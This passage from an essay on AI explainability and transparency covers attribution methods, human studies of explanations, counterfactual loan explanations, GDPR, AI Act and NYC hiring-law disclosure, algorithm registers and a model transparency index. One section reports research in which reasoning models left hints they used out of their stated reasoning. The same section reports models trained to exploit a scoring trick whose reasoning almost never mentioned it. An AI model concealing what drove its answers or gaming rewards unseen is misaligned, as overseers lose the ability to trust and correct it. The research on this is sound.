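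In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the features do not interact, it gives each feature the attribution it would have on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, meet both conditions.

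If the model is flexible enough, as neural networks generally are, no rule for reading such attributions is guaranteed to tell a rising score from a falling one better than guessing would. For instance, if a rule has at least a 0.9 probability of recognising a rising score, whatever the model, then the highest probability it can guarantee for recognising a falling score is 0.1. Ignoring the attribution and answering "rising" nine times out of ten would give the same guarantees.

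This result describes the worst case, which real networks might not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change a feature, and whether they could show if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the output at the applicant's current values, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

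None of this makes Shapley values wrong as a way of dividing the difference from a baseline, but few people want to know that. They usually want to know what would happen if something changed. The bank's staff can find this out by entering the same applicant without a job and reading the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries like this, which require only black-box access, though they calculate that it would take roughly 20,000 queries to check with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, assuming the output cannot change too abruptly.

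### When two methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found disagreements between them. One had seen two explanations of the same loan decision, with a bankruptcy counting towards refusal in one and against it in the other.

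They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top words in the same position. On images, SHAP and a method called LIME agreed closely when both rated whole regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two other methods that rated individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Two methods can disagree and both be right. In the income model whose score peaks at $45,000, SHAP gives a positive number because the applicant scores more than the baseline. A method that measures the slope gives a negative number because the score is falling at $50,000. A data scientist who knows what each method measures can choose between them. But when Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and data scientists, in 86% of the responses the participants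 used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or admitted they had no way of deciding.

### Can developers find faults this way?

*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, tested whether data scientists could use explanations to find faults in a dataset and model, a more practical skill than choosing between explanations as Krishna's participants did. The researchers watched 11 people at a large technology company work with US census records from 1994 and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Six had a generalised additive model, the readable kind that Caruana used for pneumonia patients, and five had SHAP charts for a more complicated model.

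The exercise contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill gaps, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants were suspicious. One of the others noticed the jump, wasn't sure of the reason, and still concluded that it "makes sense". Participants found about two and a half of the six problems on average, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

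The chart showed the fault clearly in this case, but several participants explained such oddities away, and some trusted the software because it was popular. The exercise had no group without explanation tools, so we can't tell whether people would have found fewer problems without them.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues gave about half the participants doctored charts that showed the least important features as the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those with the real charts, but were about as willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, roughly two thirds of participants gave the model a favourable rating for deployment. People with the additive model read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP, and found the work less demanding. This supports the case for interpretable models, although the charts differed in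 design as well as in the kind of model behind them.

In the census exercise, the questions directed people to the features with problems, but a developer often has no such clue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied models that had learned a shortcut, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays that happened to appear with one diagnosis. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge models that identified dog breeds, some of which were sound and some of which relied on a shortcut. They warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts.

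Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that affected the output. TCAV measures how much the model depends on concepts a person chose in advance, such as stripes. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced the output. The table gives participants' median rating of whether they would recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

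| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the user does not know what to look for. That conclusion is slightly too negative, since unwarned people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one. A rating of 3 might prompt further tests, but it would not stop a company from releasing the model.

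Their automated tests also found that attribution methods often highlighted the hospital tag even when the model was ignoring it, which could lead a developer to waste time on a fault that did not exist. The methods were also poor at revealing a model's reliance on a blurred background, which has no obvious object to highlight. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of scoring the methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts after all. However, an engineer might not notice a signal that a statistical measure can detect.

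### Following a clear model into a mistake

These explanations may have been poor, and people might do better with a faithful one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The participants estimated the prices of flats in New York using a model that added up weighted features. Some saw the full formula and others saw only the prediction. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others, but everyone got the same predictions for the main set of flats.

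People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary flats.

The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction for this flat was much too high. People who saw the formula could have spotted the error, but they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who saw no formula.

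The later experiments help to explain why. In one, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than before. In another, some participants saw a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had distracted people from the flat. If so, a bank might gain more by flagging unusual applicants for its loan officers than by showing the officers how the model works. However, the participants were members of the public, and a surveyor would probably have noticed the bathrooms without the note.

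### Do people make better decisions with an explanation?

The result of a single experiment can depend heavily on its task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

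The relative ability of people and AI mattered far more. One research team used the same design for several tasks, with these accuracies:

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who couldn't recognise a fake review had little basis for judging whether the AI had labelled it correctly.

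Most of those experiments used older systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, the gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI provided explanations (p = 0.002).

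This is the best general evidence that explanations help, but it is weak. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons. If the effect is real, it could be partly because a chatbot's explanations contain facts about the subject. A chemistry student who reads why an answer is correct may learn from it, even if the model reached the answer in a different way.

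Recent experiments that directly compare people with and without explanations are less encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people first attempted a difficult task alone and got 37.0% right. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to 49.8%. An explanation then left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made them more confident. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by always accepting its answer. The experiment was small, with about 27 participants, judging from its statistics.

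Explanations can also make people less selective about which predictions they follow. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only an AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations from a language model led people to follow the predictions more often, but much of the increase came from following wrong ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

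An average can also hide opposite effects. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes explanations meant to help people decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In a pilot study, some methods seemed to produce explanations that favoured the answer "human". Such explanations would help readers judge human-written texts but mislead them about AI-written ones. The main experiment, with 1,277 people, therefore allowed for different effects on the two kinds of text.

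Other experiments have identified conditions in which explanations help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. In hard mazes, people who saw the AI's route accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the chosen exit. The route made no difference in easy mazes, since people could quickly solve those themselves. A highlighted route is useful when checking it for walls takes less time than finding a new one. Most attributions can't be checked this way. For example, a loan officer who reads that income contributed 25 points cannot tell whether 25 is the right number.

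Sunnie Kim and colleagues reached a compatible result for chatbots in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot also gave its sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources let readers check the answer against something outside the model, and readers can spot a contradiction without specialist knowledge. A bank or hospital choosing an explanation tool could ask what its staff would see if the model were wrong.

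### When a language model explains itself

Chatbots can explain their answers in ordinary language, which seems to make attribution methods unnecessary. Many recent models also write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. This would be very useful if it showed what actually determined the answer.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

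Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that changed their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a trick earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use the trick almost every time, but in most of these settings their reasoning mentioned it in less than 2% of cases, so an engineer who checked only the reasoning would have missed nearly all of the cheating.

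More recent results depend on which part of a model's output researchers examine. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which misleading hints influenced 12 reasoning models with public weights. It distinguishes the reasoning a model writes first from the answer it then gives the user.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
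| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A developer who could read the reasoning would have found the hint in almost 88% of cases, compared with about a third for a user who read only the answer. Many commercial services show users only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. The 88% is much higher than Chen's figures, but the two tests used different models and hints, so the difference does not show that models have become more honest.

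Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions harmful hints more often because they conflict with the rest of its working. *Lie to Me* also describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but this test used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

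How serious it is for a model to leave out a hint it used depends on what the reader needs from the explanation. A student who has glimpsed the answer to a problem may still write a correct proof. The proof is good evidence for the answer, even though it doesn't fully explain how the student found it. That omission hardly matters to a mathematician checking the proof, but a similar one matters a great deal to a bank that wants to know whether a model considered an applicant's birthplace, because the model could write a plausible argument about income and debts either way.

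Other tests change the reasoning instead of the question. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after losing half its reasoning, it probably did not need that half. These tests may become more important as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps.

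In all the hint experiments, researchers could tell that a hint had influenced the model because they had asked the same question with and without it. Developers can also make this kind of comparison. For example, they can change an applicant's birthplace, run the model again, and repeat the test often enough to allow for randomness in its answers. The result doesn't depend on the model's explanation being accurate. But someone first has to suspect that birthplace matters, and even an incomplete explanation may give them that idea.

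## What do people subject to automated decisions gain from transparency?

Unlike a bank's engineer, a refused applicant can't rerun the model with different facts. She has the decision, perhaps a letter, and whatever else the bank gives her, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

More information could help her in four ways:

- She could learn that a model took part in the decision.
- She could understand why it went against her.
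- She could find out what to change before she applies again.
- She could find grounds to contest the decision.

She may get one of these without the others. If the bank states on its website that it uses automated tools, she learns something about the model but nothing about her case. The Houston teachers knew that an algorithm rated them and roughly how it worked, but they could not check any of their scores.

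### A refusal with numbers

Most explanation methods try to describe what happens inside a model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that people affected by a decision often don't need this. They propose counterfactual explanations, which state how the facts about a person would have had to differ for the decision to change. In their example, a lender tells someone that they were refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have been offered one if it had been £45,000 and everything else had stayed the same.

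Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 80 − 45 = 35, so she is 15 points short. She needs 15/2 = 7.5 more income, 15/3 = 5 less debt, or some mixture of the two.

| Change | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 | 35 |
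| Earn 7.5 more | 47.5 | 15 | 50 |
| Owe 5 less | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Earn 3 more and owe 3 less | 43 | 12 | 50 |

Wachter and colleagues say that an ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but which change is smallest depends on the measure. Paying off £5,000 is a smaller change than earning £7,500 more when measured in pounds, but a larger one in percentages, because her debt would fall by a third while her income would rise by about 19%. They leave the choice of measure open and suggest giving people several counterfactuals, since the smallest change may not be one a particular person can make.

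The same letter tells her that debt counted against her and how heavily, and it gives her a target for her next application. If she really owes only £10,000 and the lender's records still include a loan she has repaid, she can also see that this mistake led to the refusal and demand a correction.

Wachter and colleagues also hope to avoid disputes over trade secrets, because a counterfactual doesn't describe the model's internal workings, though it can still reveal some of them. A rival who knew that this lender's rule was a straight line would need only two rows of the table to work out exactly who passes. Each letter would reveal far less about a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

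### When the advice fails

Wachter and colleagues offer advice based only on the "current decision-making model". Suppose the applicant spends a year paying off £5,000, and meanwhile the lender retrains its model on recent defaults, which raises the weight on debt from 3 to 4. Her new score is 2 × 40 − 4 × 10 = 40, and the lender refuses her again. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a year, but it would have to lend to some people it now considers too risky.

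Other advice is impossible to follow. Nobody can become younger or change where they were born, and many people have no way to earn another £7,500. Facts about a person also tend to change together, although the definition holds everything else constant. If the applicant takes a job that pays £7,500 more but borrows £5,000 for a car to get there, her score is 2 × 47.5 − 3 × 20 = 35, the same as before. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating combined changes, such as a new career along with the income it would bring. The lender would need to know a lot about her life to choose realistic combinations.

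A counterfactual explanation describes how a model behaves, and the model's rules may not reflect how the world works. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who believes that Capricorns are more trustworthy. If a lender's model had learned that rule, the lender could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been born in early January. She couldn't change her birthday, but the explanation would give her strong grounds for a complaint.

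The choice of counterfactual therefore matters. Suppose the model also gave 15 extra points to people born in the country. "You would have passed if you had been born here" would then be as true as the advice about debt, but a lender that picks its own explanations could mention only the debt. Even if the lender gave several counterfactuals, it could still leave out birthplace unless someone else could ask for a particular one.

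### Rights to notice and explanation

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under federal rules, a lender can't give as the reason only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, she can also get a free copy and dispute any errors in it.

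These notices are less informative than a counterfactual. The official commentary on the rules lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. One of the ways it accepts for choosing the reasons is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. If such people typically have an income of 43 and a debt of 12, the applicant in the example is 6 points behind them on income and 9 points behind on debt. The lender would list debt first and income second, but would not have to say that paying off £5,000 would be enough.

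In Europe, people's right to information about automated decisions comes mainly from data protection law. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the regulation more generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

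The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer the information the GDPR requires. The customer then had to return to court to enforce that decision, and the second court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

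According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it could be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

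A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. This gives the customer more than Eric Loomis got in Wisconsin, where the formula stayed secret. But few people would go through two rounds of litigation over €10 a month, and a customer who does still relies on an official to examine the secret material.

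The ruling also builds on an earlier judgment about SCHUFA's credit scores. In that case, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Without that judgment, a scoring firm could have argued that the phone company had made the decision.

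The GDPR's protection against automated decisions generally covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further. Agent Liability EU's guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, explains that it gives people the right to have the deployer of a high-risk system explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so a loan applicant could ask about a system that only advised the loan officer.

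| | US credit notice | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Refusals of credit, with or without a model | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output |
| What the person learns | The main reasons | Which personal data counted and how | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | The lender | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The deployer |

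In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 86. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date that *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives for provisions that were neither already in force nor postponed.

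However, the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The delay also covers deployers' duty to tell people that such a system is involved in a decision about them. People have formally had the right to ask for an explanation since August 2026, but this Act does not require anyone to tell them about the system until 16 months later.

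Many people do not know the rights they already have. In a survey of 1,480 people commissioned by the Dutch data protection authority, 37% did not know that they could demand human involvement in a significant automated decision (PPC Land, *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*, 2026). The true figure may be higher. The survey also listed an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it was real, so some of those who recognised the real right were probably guessing.

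In the same survey, 19% of respondents said an organisation had made a decision against them, with or without a computer, that it could not explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the authority and 39% did not complain at all. The most common reason for not complaining was that people did not know they could.

### Do explanations make a decision seem fairer?

Much of the experimental research on affected people measures their trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course who had graded one another's essays. Software adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or careless graders. One group of students saw only their final grade, a second also read how the adjustment worked, and a third saw all of this and the original grades from their fellow students.

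The explanation affected trust only among students who got a lower grade than they expected. Those who saw only the grade trusted the system less. Those who also read how the adjustment worked did not lose trust, but those who saw the original grades as well did. Kizilcec concludes that designers should give people neither too little information nor too much. That advice suits designers who want to be trusted, but the students with the most information may have had the best reason to be suspicious, because they could see how the software had changed their grades. The groups were also small, especially after Kizilcec divided them by expectation.

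Reuben Binns and colleagues asked about justice directly in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018). Their participants read about imaginary decisions on matters such as loans, car insurance and promotion. Each decision came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- how much each fact had counted,
- which changes would have altered the result,
- a similar person from the past and what had happened to them, or
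- statistics about people in the same categories, such as age groups.

When participants saw only one kind of explanation throughout, which kind they saw made no clear difference to how just they thought the decisions were. The situation mattered more. When they could compare several kinds, they judged the explanation based on a similar person less favourably. The first result is probably the better guide to practice, because a real applicant usually gets only one letter. It gives little reason to expect that counterfactual explanations will make refusals seem fairer, even if they are more useful.

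Newer experiments find larger effects on trust. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, found that explaining a decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible did. Part of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker, but the results varied with the type of decision. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, ran two experiments in which software advised people about reporting online fraud to the Dutch police. Any form of explanation increased trust and made people more willing to follow the advice. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to a government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

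If they are right, trust is a poor measure of what affected people gain, since most of the German bank's customers accepted invented reasons. A better experiment would tell some participants about a decision based on incorrect data, such as a wrong income, and count how many found the error.

### Job seekers in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was meant to give people information they could act on before any decision. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote have had to pay for an independent audit each year, publish the results and notify applicants. An applicant who dislikes the results can apply elsewhere. The employer does not have to offer an assessment by a person instead, unless another law requires it.

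The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 40/50 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city only requires the employer to publish the ratio and does not forbid tools that fall below 0.8.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these disclosures as job seekers would, in October and November 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice, including 11 that had published both.

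Most of the others may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score decides the matter alone, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two firms buy the same software. One weights its score at 50%, the interview at 30% and references at 20%, so the law applies. The other weights the score at 30% and the interview and references at 35% each, so the law does not apply. Outsiders cannot see these weights, so they cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The study's term for this is "null compliance." Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

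The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, so 13 is probably an undercount. Most of the employers were ones that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample is of little use for judging warehouses or shops. But the study's findings about usability do not depend on these totals. Employers put the documents in website footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often next to similar-looking reports on pay or diversity. None of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and only three of the notices listed the kinds of data the tool used.

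Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which seemed suspiciously few. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level and that some clients had paid for an audit but declined to publish it. Employers have a motive to withhold a bad audit, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the law's fines start at $500. One employer took down an audit that had reported ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Gerchick et al. (2025) later gathered every public audit they could find up to early November 2024 and found 44, a small number for a city the size of New York.

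Official enforcement did little to solve the problem. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 called enforcement by the city department responsible for the law "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 (Langley, *NYC Local Law 144*, 2026). The Comptroller's press release says that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing (reproduced by the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Applicants were therefore often unaware that a tool had screened them.

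This is unsurprising because the department relied on complaints, and an applicant who does not know about a tool has no reason to complain that its audit is missing. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. More inspections would only partly help, because employers could still avoid being covered by the law by changing the weight they give a tool's score. A simpler rule would require notice whenever software scores an applicant, however much the score counts.

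### Who reads a public register?

Governments have tried to inform people more generally by listing the algorithms they use on a public website. The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 with 109 entries from 14 organisations, according to ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study of its users for the interior ministry. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) reports that it had 1,074 entries by September 2025. This may still be a small part of the total. The campaign group Open State Foundation estimated in *Maar transparantie is wel mogelijk* (2024) that after two years the register contained only 2% of the government algorithms with a significant effect on people.

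KPMG's *Algoritme vertrouwensmonitor 2024* (2025) surveyed 1,006 Dutch people and found that 15% knew of the algorithm register, up from 9% a year earlier. After reading what such registers are for, 36% thought they increased trust in algorithms and 34% thought they did not.

ICTU's researchers held 43 conversations with actual or potential users, but only four were with ordinary citizens, and the rest were with regulators, academics, civil servants and the like. Most participants found the website clear and reliable. They also found many empty or poorly completed fields, and several could not reach the full list of algorithms without the interviewer's help. A search for "parkeren" (to park) returned nothing, while "parkeer" worked. Some pointed out that a person with a problem usually knows which organisation made the decision but not what its algorithm is called.

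The register does not serve professionals very well either. For *Algorithm Registers* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen interviewed 27 people who produce or use Dutch registers and analysed 33 policy documents. Public bodies disclosed information selectively, and neither campaigners nor oversight authorities found the result useful. *The map is not the territory* (2025) reports that Rotterdam's Court of Auditors could not tell whom the city's register was meant to inform. It also describes complaints that the register is both too technical and not technical enough.

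British research suggests that citizens want information about government algorithms to be published but do not expect to read it. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes several weeks of discussion with members of the public, 32 of whom took part to the end. They thought the government should publish everything about its algorithms, but said they would probably look at it only if something went wrong and expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. For more serious uses, they wanted a letter or sign telling them that an algorithm was involved, what it was for and how to ask a question. Thirty-two people cannot represent the country, but they had weeks to consider the subject. The UK government has since made algorithm records compulsory, as *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025)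 explains. This should increase the amount of published information, but it won't directly tell people when an algorithm is used in a decision about them.

The Dutch government decided in September 2025 not to make registration legally required for now. The state secretary responsible wrote in a letter to parliament (2025) that the register was mainly for citizens but increasingly served authorities, regulators and researchers.

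### Seeing without the power to act

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the belief that people who can see inside a system can therefore hold it to account. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which match what happened in New York and the Netherlands. Disclosure leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. An organisation can bury an important fact among unimportant ones. If people learn about a harm but have no power to stop it, they may just become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software instead of looking for the truth inside the code.

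A job seeker who finds an audit under Local Law 144 with a ratio of 0.6 can decline to apply, but someone who needs work may have to apply anyway. The law does not stop the employer from continuing to use the tool. Other discrimination laws may still apply, but the job seeker would have to file a complaint or sue under them.

People affected by automated decisions could benefit from transparency without reading anything themselves if journalists, campaigners or regulators read the disclosures for them. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS shows how much outsiders can achieve with the right data, but it used individual scores and arrest records, which a register does not contain. Nieuwenhuizen's interviews with watchdogs suggest that registers built for everybody give these experts too little information. Bits of Freedom found that eight of the ten largest Dutch municipalities missed the legal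 deadline for answering its requests for more documents.

Having to disclose information might also change an organisation's behaviour before anyone reads it. Nieuwenhuizen, who calls algorithm registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise", thinks they may have this disciplining effect because officials have to find out which algorithms they use and consider the risks before they can fill in an entry. In New York, one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city in order to comply with the law. This effect answers Ananny and Crawford's objection because it does not require job seekers to have any power. But the evidence comes from a handful of interviews and one firm, and the same fear of exposure apparently led other employers to withhold their audits.

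People often need information before they can use the power they have. The Dutch survey drew on the real case of Jason, who had waited a long time for social housing without ever being invited to view a home. He asked for his personal data and discovered that the software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage. He could have learned from a public register that such software existed, but only his own record could show the mistake. Ananny and Crawford could accept all of this, since they object to treating transparency as enough, not to information itself. Jason had a legal right to see his data and have errors corrected, but he first had to suspect that something was wrong. Only 36% of the survey's respondents thought an algorithm was a likely cause of a situation like his.

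## How much do AI companies disclose, and do disclosure laws change it?

Jason could demand his file because European law gives people a right to data about themselves, but no similar right covers how a company built a foundation model, a large model that other firms adapt to many uses. Until recently, companies such as OpenAI and Google could choose whether to tell the public how they had trained these models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much the companies publish, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have begun to require some disclosure.

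### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index began in October 2023. Its researchers check whether a company discloses 100 facts, called indicators, about itself and its flagship model, and give one point for each fact disclosed in enough detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 34 indicators on what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, including its risks, and 36 on what happens after release. One indicator, for example, is the amount of computing power used in the final training run.

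The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. It wrote reports for six others from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), AI companies' average transparency score was 37 in 2023. It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed much less about some topics than others.

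| Topic | Average share of points, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 26% |
| Who uses the model and with what benefits | 29% |
| Where the training data came from | 31% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| How the company releases and updates the model | 69% |

Companies say most about the rules their customers must follow and least about what went into their models. Wan and colleagues suggest they hold back because copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and because they may regard their computing power as a competitive advantage. No company said how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model, so readers could not tell whether leaked answers had inflated the results. Ten of the 13 companies gave no information about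 environmental impact. Only IBM and Writer, which sells models to businesses, said what their models had cost. IBM said one small model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data.

Companies that publish their models' weights do not always disclose much else. Among those that do publish them, IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are far better known, averaged about 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

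### Did companies become less transparent in 2025?

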